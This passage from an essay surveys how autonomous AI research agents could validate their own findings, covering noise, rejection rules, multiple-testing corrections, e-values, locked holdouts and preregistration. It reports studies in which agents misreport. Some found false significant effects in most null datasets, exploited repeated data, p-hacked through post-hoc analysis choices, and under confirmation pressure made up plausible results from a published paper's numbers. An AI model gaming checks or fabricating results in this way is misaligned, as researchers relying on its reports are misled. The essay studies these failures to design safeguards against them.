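# What an AI research system would need in order to accept or reject its own findings without routine human checking

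## What it means to settle a finding, and who does it now

An AI research system consists of one or more agents, which are language models that can run code and use other tools. It chooses its own next steps and can propose a hypothesis, write and run an experiment, read the result and draft a report. Its output is a set of claims, each a single statement that can be true or false. A claim becomes a finding once a person or a system accepts it as a basis for later work. People still make that decision in most cases. A system that made it instead would have to do several things that running experiments does not require.

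A small example is autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It gives an agent the training script of a small language model and about five minutes of computing time per experiment. The agent edits the script, trains the model and checks the validation loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts text outside its training data. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the earlier version. VentureBeat reported that the agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

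Some of what the program counts as progress is luck. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure opened, a reader pointed out that the last "kept improvement" on the project's chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. The seed only fixes the random numbers used in training, so a lower loss from a new seed is not evidence of a better way to train a model. Other gains were real. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that after a two-day run of about 700 experiments, Karpathy applied the 20 or so successful changes to a larger model and cut its training time by 11 percent. The loop keeps any change that lowers the loss, so it does not distinguish between the two kinds of gain.

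Before believing such a gain, a careful scientist would:

- decide before the run how large a gain must be to count, and drop whatever falls short;
- rerun the unchanged code to learn how much the score moves by chance;
- rerun the winning version with new seeds, and take out its edits one at a time to see which of them matter;
- score the winner on data that played no part in choosing it;
- keep a full log, failures included, from which someone else could rebuild the result;
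- sign the claim, and correct or withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong.

Rejecting a finding correctly depends on knowing the noise, meaning how much scores vary by chance. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) includes a measurement of this from a version of autoresearch on an Apple desktop computer. Over 26 five-minute runs, the same recipe's score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.038. Halving the network's depth setting improved the score by about nine times that amount, which chance can hardly explain. A gain of 0.028, the total from Karpathy's overnight run, would have been too small to distinguish from noise on that machine. Karpathy's hardware and settings were different and the noise there may have been far smaller, so each setup needs its own measurement. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that uses such a measurement to decide which findings to reject.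 The agents accept a gain of more than two standard deviations immediately, but accept a smaller one only if a second run with a new seed also beats the current best.

Validation means checking the claims that survive. A validator is whatever decides whether a claim passes, whether a person, a test, a laboratory assay, a proof checker or another model. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) presents a research agent for aerospace control problems. The agent reruns its best result with new random seeds, then removes its edits one by one. Fresh data matter as much as fresh seeds, because picking the best of several noisy scores favours the lucky ones. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep each rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on unseen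 questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

Comparing two test results can show apparent gains even when the model hasn't changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested one model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, without training it in between, and took one answer per problem each time. The model seemed to have gained the ability to solve 6 problems and lost the ability to solve 9. Anyone who had trained the model between the tests would probably have attributed both changes to the training.

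The log records provenance, meaning which data, code, tools, decisions and agents produced a claim. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), about a system for robot navigation research, describes a simple version in which each experiment has a card that holds the prediction and the outcome and that nobody can change afterwards. Without a record and access to the materials, outsiders have to take a result on trust. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19 percent gain from 37 overnight experiments with autoresearch, but the experiments used internal company data, so outsiders cannot rerun them.

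Signing the claim means being accountable for the finding, which means explaining it, correcting it and bearing the consequences if it is wrong. An agent can draft an explanation or a correction, but the consequences still fall on the people and organisations that run the agent or publish its results.

### Two ways of being wrong

Agents judge their own experiments poorly when the results are noisy. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' verdicts with logged results on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model faster, and on chip design. Of the experiments that agents called improvements, only 16 percent on the speedrun and 29 percent on chip design had beaten the run's best result so far. On the speedrun, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments then built on a gain that was not real.

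A careful agent with ordinary error rates can produce figures this low when few of the changes it tests help. The false-positive rate is the share of cases with no real effect in which the system reports one, and the detection rate is the share of cases with a real effect in which the system reports it. The table shows both for an imaginary batch of 700 changes to a training script, of which 35 help.

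| | System reports an improvement | System reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change really helps | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Change does nothing | 95 | 570 | 665 |

The detection rate here is 28 out of 35, or 80 percent, a figure chosen for illustration. The false-positive rate of 95 out of 665, or one in seven, is realistic. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites an estimate, based on 693 runs of unchanged code, that a check with a single seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements. The system in the table reports 123 improvements, of which only 28, or 23 percent, are real. Shi and colleagues measured this kind of percentage. It depends on how many good ideas the system tries as well as on how well it judges them, so it cannot stand in for either of the other two rates.

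Anyone judging such a system needs to know both its false positive rate and its detection rate, because a system that never reports anything has no false positives but is useless. Making a system stricter usually makes it miss more real effects. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) found that agents given a significance level to apply reported fewer false effects but also missed more real ones.

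### Workflow closure and scientific closure

*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) distinguishes two things that are easy to confuse when a system runs by itself. Workflow closure means that the system completes a research cycle, from idea through experiment and write-up to evaluation, without human intervention, and that its own evaluators give the verdict. Scientific closure means that a claim stays answerable to evidence, validators and critics outside the system that produced it. For scientific closure, the paper requires plural objectives, independent validation and uptake by a research community.

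Under plural objectives, a result has to satisfy several aims that no single score can replace. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) explains how a candidate can raise its average score by doing better on easy cases while doing much worse on hard ones, so that the loop selects it over a sounder rival. More reruns would not help, because the average really is higher.

Independent validation requires a validator that is not functionally identical to whatever produced the finding. An assay or a proof checker can meet this condition, but a model reviewing its own paper does not, because it is likely to miss the same errors it missed when writing the paper. Uptake means that other researchers can contest the result, reuse it and build it into their own work.

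Loops designed to run cheaply and without interruption tend to replace each condition for settling a finding with something internal: a single score, a self-review, or a document formatted like a paper. All 21 systems that Wang and colleagues audited made each of these substitutions at least in part. Autoresearch is the clearest case because its only score is a loss figure that the loop computes itself. Karpathy's test on a larger model was done outside the loop, and it is the best reason to believe the 11 percent figure.

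Outside validation is slow, and a loop that runs hundreds of experiments a day cannot wait for peer review of each. Wang and colleagues accept this and ask for outside checks at the points where a claim gains standing, letting internal scores guide the search until then. They concede that human science has always relied on proxies and imperfect review. They think the new risk is that one fast loop can go from idea to verdict without the friction that separate laboratories, methods and incentives provide. The worry is plausible, but their audit classifies designs and does not compare error rates, so it cannot show how much of this friction is enough.

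Wang and colleagues count proof checkers, laboratory assays and test data locked away in advance as outside validators, as long as the outcome decides whether the system keeps a claim. A system could therefore meet the condition of independent validation without routine human checking, in which a person inspects every consequential result before it is accepted. Uptake involves other researchers, but none of them has to approve each result beforehand.

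### Levels of autonomy

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of the field, defines five levels according to who does the work, who verifies it and who is accountable for it.

| Level | Name | Who does the work | Who accepts or rejects results |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Human only | People | People |
| L1 | Human-led, AI-assisted | People, with AI help on limited tasks such as literature search and drafting | People |
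| L2 | Human-verified, AI-executed | AI does substantial parts, sometimes a whole pipeline | People |
| L3 | AI-led, human-assisted | AI coordinates most of the workflow | AI in ordinary cases; people supervise and handle exceptions |
| L4 | AI-autonomous | AI, from end to end | AI, though institutions may still oversee and audit it |

The last column changes between L2 and L3. According to the survey, that boundary is "not determined by pipeline length alone". The AI Scientist, a system from 2024, covers every stage by generating ideas, writing code, running experiments, drafting papers and simulating peer review. The survey still places it at L2 because researchers have to judge whether its hypotheses are meaningful, its experiments valid and its papers usable.

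It is practical to draw the line at acceptance because removing the human check there is a larger step than automating another stage. At L2, a person should see a mistake from any stage before other work depends on it. Automating another stage produces more claims but keeps that check. Without it, the workflow itself must supply the evidence, rejections, record and accountability that the person used to provide. In May 2026, the survey found no field with convincing evidence of robust L3. The computational and formal sciences came closest because their results are digital and quick to check.

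The survey names five qualities that the person who accepts a result at L2 weighs. A result is novel if it goes beyond recombining existing literature. It is valid if the question, method, execution and evidence together justify the conclusion, which the survey calls the decisive criterion. It has impact if it matters beyond the task at hand. It is reliable if the system would get the same answer with other seeds, prompts or tools. It has provenance if someone can trace the claim back to its sources after the work is over.

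The survey warns against "authority borrowing", its term for presenting strength in one of these qualities as if it implied the others. For example, the change of seed in Karpathy's chart had good provenance, because the chart recorded it openly, and anyone could repeat it by setting the same seed, but it was still invalid as a claim about better training. A high benchmark score is likewise evidence for only some of the five qualities.

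### From DENDRAL to the systems of 2026

Older systems made their reasoning easier to inspect. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) begins its history with DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred molecular structures from mass-spectrometry data. DENDRAL searched through possible structures using explicit chemical rules, and chemists could interpret its conclusions. Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes, represented its background knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic. It chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that Adam and related systems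 logged hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form, so that other people could audit each claim. Agents based on language models cover far more subjects, but their developers publish code more often than the run traces an auditor would need.

In 2026, AI systems can do more research than any laboratory could supervise step by step. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents run about 10,000 experiments on a speedrun whose goal is to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. The best agent needed 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a version of the contest in which a record must be an average over eight seeds, so a single lucky run cannot set one. In biology, a system called Robin proposed two drug candidates for a form of macular degeneration, an eye disease, and laboratory assays confirmed their effect. In mathematics,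 agents write proofs that a program verifies step by step. In all three fields, results can be checked without relying on the agent's opinion of its own work. Where no such check exists, a researcher usually reads the output and decides whether to accept it, which is why the survey places even the longest pipelines at L2.

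## Setting a rejection rule and keeping to it across many attempts

A rejection rule is a condition, fixed before anyone looks at the data, under which a research system will drop a claim. A system without one decides how much evidence is enough after seeing the evidence. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result in 54 to 98 percent of cases, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the low end. Testing a single hypothesis chosen in advance, at the usual 5 percent level, would produce a significant result in 5 percent of cases.

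### Writing the rule down

A good rule is specific enough for a program to apply. Suppose the agent in autoresearch proposes to halve the batch size, the number of examples the model processes in each training step. Before the first run, the agent or its operator would:

1. state the claim in a form that can be false, here that the smaller batch lowers the validation loss of this model on this machine;
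2. name the comparison, which is the same script with the old batch size, trained on the same data for the same five minutes;
3. set the threshold, for example that the average loss must fall by at least 0.02;
4. say what result would sink the claim, which is any smaller fall, however good some of the individual runs look;
5. fix when the search stops, here after 29 runs of each version;
6. count every attempt, including the batch sizes that the agent tried and abandoned.

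Results on the Apple desktop computer had a standard deviation of 0.038. Averaging 29 runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.01, so the threshold of 0.02 is two standard deviations. A change with no effect would pass about 2 percent of the time, and a real gain of 0.028 would pass about 79 percent of the time. The 58 runs take nearly five hours. A loop that tries a hundred ideas overnight does not have time to run this test on each one, but it can use quick comparisons to pick candidates and save the full test for the few it proposes to keep.

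Ding and colleagues observe that agents check that an experiment ran and that a number changed, but rarely check that the two conditions differed only in the variable under test. They also describe hypotheses that sound scientific but imply no experiment that could refute them. If nobody can complete step 4, the system should drop the claim before using any computing time on it. An agent may still break a written rule, because agents sometimes ignore evidence they gathered themselves.

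### Agents that set their own threshold

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) measured how agents decide when nobody tells them how much evidence to require. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight candidate predictors. It could make up to 40 calls to run code or record a model it had tried. It then reported whether its model would forecast returns better than the average of all past returns. Liu generated the data and so knew the right answer. In 110 samples, no predictor had any value. In another 80, one predictor had a weak but real signal, explaining 1 percent of the variation in returns.

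The baseline was a conventional statistical procedure that ran one regression test for each of the eight predictors and one for the average return of the past year, then corrected for running nine tests. It reported a signal in 8 percent of the empty samples, compared with 16 to 44 percent for the agents.

Liu then added one sentence to the instructions for the three commercial agents, telling them to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5 percent level after accounting for every specification they had evaluated.

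| | False positives, no rule | False positives, 5% rule | Detection, no rule | Detection, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | not run | 44% | not run |
| Conventional test | 8% | – | 56% | – |

Liu reran Sol and Terra without the rule alongside the runs with it, in case OpenAI had changed the models since the original runs. The figures without the rule for these two models come from the reruns. In the original runs, the false-positive rate was 16 percent for Sol and 44 percent for Terra.

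Without a rule, Opus and Terra detected more real signals than the conventional test, but they also accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test to match each agent's false-positive rate, none of the three commercial agents had a clear advantage over it. Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, did worse than the loosened test by 26 to 42 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favors the test, because each series contained at most one simple linear predictor, which is exactly what the test looked for. Agents might do better on more complicated patterns.

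The added sentence worked, in that it changed 100 verdicts from positive to not positive and none the other way. It did not prove that agents can hold a false-positive rate of 5 percent, because the 95 percent interval around Opus's measured 3 percent extends to 8 percent. The loss of detection also varied between models in a way that their earlier behaviour did not predict. Sol detected 6 percent of the signals and Terra 15 percent, whereas a conventional test with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would detect about 25 percent, so both agents gave up more detection than the rule required. Opus did not, since it detected 45 percent, compared with about 39 percent for an equally strict test. Anyone who adds such a sentence to a prompt therefore has to measure its effect on data with known answers, separately for each model.

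Wording unrelated to evidence also moves the threshold. In a separate experiment on 160 samples, some with a signal and some without, Liu appended a sentence about earlier research.

| Share of samples with a positive verdict | Told that a signal is very unlikely | No such sentence | Told that research points to a real signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
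| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The data were identical in all three columns. The optimistic sentence also raised the number of positive verdicts on samples with no signal. Some of Terra's models had exploited repeated sequences in these data. But even when Liu counted all of those cases against the effect, the gap between optimistic and sceptical wording was still 42 points.

Pressure to confirm a finding can raise an agent's accuracy, but it can also lead the agent to invent results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), a prompt that nudged agents towards confirmation raised the accuracy of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 62.1 to 74.1 percent, largely because Codex gave up less often after errors. Claude Code's accuracy barely changed. When an analysis could not be completed, both agents recognised this correctly without the nudge, but with it they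 made up plausible results using numbers from the published paper they were trying to reproduce. A rejection rule matters most when the right answer is that there is no result.

Asking the agent how confident it is does not solve the problem. Without the 5 percent rule, the commercial agents gave a positive verdict exactly when they put the probability of success at 50 percent or more, so the number added little to the verdict. The probabilities they gave with positive verdicts were also too high. In the main experiment these averaged between 59 and 69 percent, but the agents' models beat the benchmark in only 35 to 48 percent of those cases.

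### How many of the positive reports are true

A simple formula gives the share of positive reports that are true, which was 23 percent in the imaginary batch of 700 changes. If a share *b* of the tested hypotheses is true, the detection rate is *D* and the false-positive rate is *F*, the result is

*bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

Suppose Opus judges 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, at the rates Liu measured. Without the rule, it reports 74 of the true hypotheses and 306 of the 900 false ones, so about 20 percent of its positive reports are true. With the rule, it reports 45 true hypotheses and 27 false ones, so about 63 percent are true. The rule removes 279 false positives but also loses 29 true hypotheses. If the false-positive rate under the rule were 8 percent, the top of Liu's interval, Opus would report 72 false hypotheses and only 38 percent of its positive reports would be true.

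The share of tested hypotheses that are true matters as much as the rule. If only one in a hundred were true, Opus with the rule would report 4.5 true hypotheses and about 30 false ones per thousand tested, so 13 percent of its positive reports would be true. A system that can easily generate many ideas probably works closer to one true hypothesis in a hundred than to one in ten, and it needs a threshold well below 5 percent. A looser rule can still make sense for screening when followed by a reliable second test that takes few resources, but it makes much less sense when later experiments build directly on each accepted result.

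### Counting the attempts

Each additional test is another chance for luck to produce a positive. If the significance level is α, a test of an effect that does not exist comes out negative with probability 1 − α. With *m* independent tests of this kind, all of them come out negative with probability (1 − α)^*m*, so the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − α)^*m*.

For twelve tests at the 5 percent level, this is 46 percent.

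An agent can run that many tests without its user noticing. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent checked all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities per month, with a p-value of 0.019. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. Ten variables would make 45 pairs, and in 45 independent tests with no real effects, the smallest p-value would be 0.019 or lower about 58 percent of the time.

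The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests *m*, so with α at 0.05 and twelve tests, each p-value has to be at or below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5 percent or less, whether or not the tests are independent. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

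The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among reported effects. It accepts the effects with the *k* smallest p-values, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *k*α/*m*. The usual guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of dependence. The table applies each procedure to an invented set of twelve p-values: 0.001, 0.0043, 0.012, 0.016, 0.03 and seven above 0.05.

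| Procedure | Limits for the five smallest p-values | Effects reported |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 for each | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 0.0042 for each | 1 |
| Holm | 0.0042, 0.0045, 0.0050, 0.0056, 0.0063 | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.0042, 0.0083, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.0208 | 4 |

Holm's method suits a system that will publish only a handful of claims and must avoid even one false one. If the system is screening hundreds of candidates and can tolerate a known share of errors, it can control the false discovery rate instead.

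All three corrections need the true value of *m*. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent which tries many tests, metrics or seeds and presents the one that passes is p-hacking, whether or not it recognizes this, and that a typical pipeline keeps no record of the comparisons it discarded. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a system that corrects for every test attempted while the agent debugs its code. This is stricter than what most human analysts do, but it is sensible because an agent that reruns a test after fixing a bug has seen the earlier result and may have looked for the bug because of it.

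Even a complete log of tests may not be enough to show that a result is valid. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues studied often corrected their results for multiple testing, but the corrections did not make the results valid, because the agents had chosen which tests to correct for after seeing the data. For example, an agent studying the minimum wage might look at a summary of the data and decide to report on teenagers instead of adults because the result for teenagers looks promising. Its log would then list only one formal test.

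Even a mild preference for good-looking results can nearly double the false-positive rate. Suppose an agent has two possible analyses and picks the first with a probability of one minus its p-value, so that it favours the first when the result looks strong. If there is no effect, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the first analysis half the time. The probability that it picks this analysis and also finds a p-value below 0.05 is 0.04875. Among the cases where it picks the first analysis, the false-positive rate is therefore 0.04875 divided by 0.5, or 9.75 percent, instead of 5 percent.

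Gunsilius and colleagues correct for this by replaying the agent, which nobody can do with a human analyst. They draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's final code on each, which takes little compute. They separate the favourable subsamples, where the p-value is at least as small as the one the agent reported, from the rest. Then they restart the agent from its original prompt on subsamples from both groups and record how often it arrives at the same analysis. They divide its rate on the favourable subsamples by its overall rate and multiply the reported p-value by the result. If the agent is twice as likely to choose the analysis on favourable subsamples as it is overall, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06.

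In a reanalysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. In simulations, a correction that replays the agent brought false-positive rates close to 5 percent. The correction takes a lot of computation because each replay is a full run of the agent, and in some of the experiments choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as executing it. It also relies on the agent to describe its own analysis accurately, and it does not cover time series or spatial data.

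### Evidence that can accumulate

A research system often runs one test, looks at the result and then decides whether to run another. Ordinary p-values are not valid when used this way. Someone who checks the p-value after every batch of data and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will eventually get such a result by chance, even if there is no real effect.

E-values were developed for this situation. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of a bettor who bets against the null hypothesis that there is no effect. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair, and a bettor who starts with one unit of money can expect to have no more than one unit at any later time. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is therefore at most one in 20. The rejection rule is to declare an effect the first time the bettor's money reaches 1/α units. As *Anytime-Valid Inference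 in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, the false-positive rate then stays at or below α no matter how often the researcher looks at the results or why they stop.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this rule into a system of agents called POPPER. One agent works out something measurable that should hold if the main hypothesis is true and designs a test of it. Another runs the test and returns a p-value *p*. The system converts it into an e-value with the formula

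*e* = κ*p*^(κ − 1),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5 this is 0.5/√*p*. The system multiplies the e-values as they come in and stops when the product reaches 1/α or the budget runs out.

One of their examples is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. At α = 0.1, the capital has to reach 10 for the system to accept the hypothesis. A test for physical interactions between proteins gave a p-value of 1, which halved the capital to 0.5. A test for correlated gene activity across tissues gave 0.0088, which multiplied the capital by 5.3 to 2.67. A third test, on genetic variants that affect the gene's activity, produced no p-value. The fourth, on rare mutations, gave 0.00047, which multiplied the capital by 23. The final capital was 30.78, so the system accepted the hypothesis. (The arithmetic works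 if the third test also halved the capital.)

On three benchmarks with a target false-positive rate of 10 percent, POPPER's actual rate was between 8 and 10 percent, and its detection rate was between 58 and 64 percent. Replacing e-values with Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, raised the false-positive rate to between 17 and 31 percent. The flexibility of e-values makes any single test harder to pass. To pass at α = 0.1 in one step, a p-value has to be 0.0025 or lower, which is 40 times stricter than an ordinary test.

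The guarantee depends on two conditions that agents can break. The agent that designs a test must not have seen the data it will use, so POPPER shows it only the names and descriptions of the columns. Each test must also be relevant to the main hypothesis, meaning that if the main effect does not exist, the effect under test does not exist either. When the researchers removed the step that filters out irrelevant tests, false positives rose to 30 percent or more on both gene benchmarks. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a weak model, false positives reached 78 percent on one of these benchmarks even with the filter. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure. The models are from 2024 and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but the betting argument still fails whenever a test is irrelevant or its p-value is wrong.

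### Keeping the search away from the data that judge it

A locked holdout is data that the agent cannot see and that an outside program uses once, to test the final claim. Liu tried this on the same simulated returns, using a fixed test on 360 later months. The test gave at most 5 percent false positives and detected 25 to 28 percent of the real signals that the commercial agents had looked for. Opus detected 45 percent when it applied the 5 percent sentence itself, so the fixed test was more dependable but missed more real signals. The holdout also has to be independent of the data used for the search. In one set of Liu's simulations, the same sequences of returns occurred in both periods, and some of the agents' models exploited the repetition.

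When data arrive in batches, a system can get much of this protection without setting any data aside. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, randomly assigned a pretend treatment to people and products in real databases, so the true effect was zero. Eleven language models then had ten rounds to improve the analysis of each experiment. They could change only how the analysis adjusted for each person's or product's history, such as the number of orders a customer placed in the previous 90 days. Such adjustments make the estimate more precise.

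In one version, the models saw the estimated effect after each attempt and then chose which analysis to report. They falsely reported an effect in 9.6 to 12.5 percent of experiments, depending on the model. In the other version, which the researchers call Lock Before Reveal, the models had to finalize the analysis of each batch before seeing its outcomes, which could influence only the analysis of later batches. The false positive rate was between 5.4 and 7.9 percent. The models' first attempts, made before they had seen any outcomes, had an average rate of 7.5 percent, so the search no longer added false positives. The order of events made the difference, because the rate went back up to between 8.8 and 12.1 percent when the researchers ran the analyses proposed under Lock Before Reveal on the complete data and reported the most significant one.

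This scheme still uses every observation in the estimate. He and colleagues compared it with the standard method, which used three of the ten batches for the search and the other seven for the estimate. The standard method gave confidence intervals 2 to 7 percent wider than no adjustment, while a fuller version of their agent gave intervals 13 to 17 percent narrower. Their method requires a supply of unseen batches and a question that stays the same throughout. The fixed question probably also explains why searching on the same outcomes only doubled the false-positive rate here, whereas agents free to choose any finding reported one in more than half of the empty datasets.

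Many systems have only one test set, which their developers want to use hundreds of times. The agent learns something about the test set from each score it sees, and it adapts its later proposals to what it has learned. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, limit what the agent can learn by telling it only which of its candidates passed, if any. Later candidates can then depend on the test set only through the history of these decisions, and the number of possible histories is finite. If the agent proposes *K* candidates per round and *p* candidates have passed before round *t*, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p* histories, where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the *p* successful rounds. The method, called REUSE, divides the 5 percent error allowance among all the comparisons that could occur in any history.

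With eight candidates per round, each comparison's share falls from about 0.0016 in the first round to about 5 × 10^−23 in round 200, after five successes. The improvement needed to pass grows far more slowly, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the share. With 10,000 test questions, and candidates whose results differ from the current system's on a tenth of them, the smallest improvement that the test reliably detects rises from 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Late in a search, when most remaining improvements are small, the method will miss many of them. In a test in which a language model spent 200 rounds improving a classifier, up to 20.7 percent of the changes accepted by other methods were false improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final systems came within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

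*Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) takes the decision away from the agent. Its agents propose factors, which are rules for ranking stocks by expected return. A separate program that the agents cannot change bets each day that a factor's ranking will predict the next day's returns, counting only days after the agent submitted the factor. The capital built up by these bets is the factor's e-value, and the program combines e-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to allow for many candidates. With room for 2,000 candidates and a 5 percent limit on false discoveries, the first factor to pass needs a capital of 40,000, and the *k*-th needs 40,000 divided by *k*.

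In runs on seven to ten years of Chinese stock prices, this program accepted about 12 factors per run whose edge was too small to be worth trading, whether a simple script or a language model proposed them. Three shortcuts, such as checking an ordinary test every day until it passes, accepted between 86 and 196 such factors with the script and between 37 and 78 with the language model. The program's advantage depends on what counts as too small an edge, and it was only two- to threefold when the edge was measured against the trading costs of each type of factor.

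The main drawback was that a good factor took about 500 trading days to pass. The resulting portfolio also had a lower return for its risk than one that accepted everything. A factor with half the edge needs almost three times as long, and a cleverer betting scheme would not shorten the wait much, because the information arrives slowly. Qu and colleagues also tried a simpler outside rule, which waited 500 days and then tested each factor once with a correction for multiple testing. With four types of factor, it accepted 16 weak factors per run, compared with 12 for the betting scheme. With nine types, it accepted 41, compared with 10. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any sound rule that the agent could not influence. The betting scheme adds the freedom to decide on any day, and its very high bar keeps out factors with a small edge.

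### Preregistration

Preregistration means putting a dated plan on public record before the test. It is mandatory for clinical trials but less common elsewhere, partly because it makes extra work for researchers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems register every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable repository before they start a simulation or an automated laboratory test. The extra work would be trivial for an AI system, since registering a hypothesis would take one automatic call. The entries would supply the count of attempts needed to correct for multiple testing and would preserve failed hypotheses, which journals seldom publish. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues concede that getting developers to agree on one repository and use it would be hard.

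A dated plan protects against p-hacking only if the data do not yet exist or the system cannot reach them. Otherwise the system can run its tests privately and register the hypothesis that worked. The problem is acute when a language model is the measuring instrument, for example when it labels thousands of texts, because anyone can run the model as often as they like before filing a plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to a model that nobody has released yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it and runs it on the first eligible model to appear afterwards. The plan has to specify:

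- which future models qualify, precisely enough for an outsider to decide;
- the full prompts and settings;
- the formula that turns the model's outputs into a result, and the statistical test;
- what happens to invalid outputs, and how many of them disqualify a model.

The researchers tested the idea on two tasks designed to have no real effect. In one, models had to spot AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the later day should come out lower half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models and looked for combinations that produced a false effect. The false effect disappeared with the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. In the part of the study they had preregistered,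 it disappeared in six of seven cases. When a dishonest researcher picked the most promising combination, the protection fell to about 60 percent at worst.

Some of these false effects were probably due to chance. On the diary task, a combination counted as successful manipulation if the model chose the later day in at least 53 of 100 cases. A model that guessed at random would reach 53 about 31 percent of the time, so a chance result would fail to recur about 69 percent of the time, close to the 73 percent that Thomas and colleagues found. This makes it hard to say how much of the protection comes from differences between models and how much from measuring again. The safeguard also still lets through about a quarter of false effects, which makes it far weaker than a 5 percent rule. But it requires almost nothing except a wait, and the median wait would have been 10.3 days between August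 2025 and May 2026.

The choice among these safeguards depends mainly on where new data come from. Preregistration takes the least effort and works well when the experiment has yet to happen, as in most laboratory research, but the system then needs another experiment to test any surprising pattern it notices. A locked holdout suits a fixed dataset. It reserves part of the data, which makes real effects harder to detect, and it becomes less reliable with repeated use unless the agent learns only whether it passed. An outside program that scores new data as they arrive can remain reliable even if the agent adapts to its verdicts, but it takes a long time to reach them when the data are noisy. An operator can also combine safeguards, for example by having the program that holds the data release them only once a plan is on file, so that the plan's date proves the agent wrote it before seeing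 the data.

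## Testing whether a conclusion follows the evidence

A rejection rule sets how strong the evidence for a claim must be, but it cannot show that the system's conclusion came from that evidence. A language model is trained on much of the scientific literature, so it may have an answer before it sees the data. It can then run a sensible analysis and report the answer it already had. This does little harm when the answer is a textbook fact, but it matters much more for a new finding, where the answer may be wrong and only the data can correct it.

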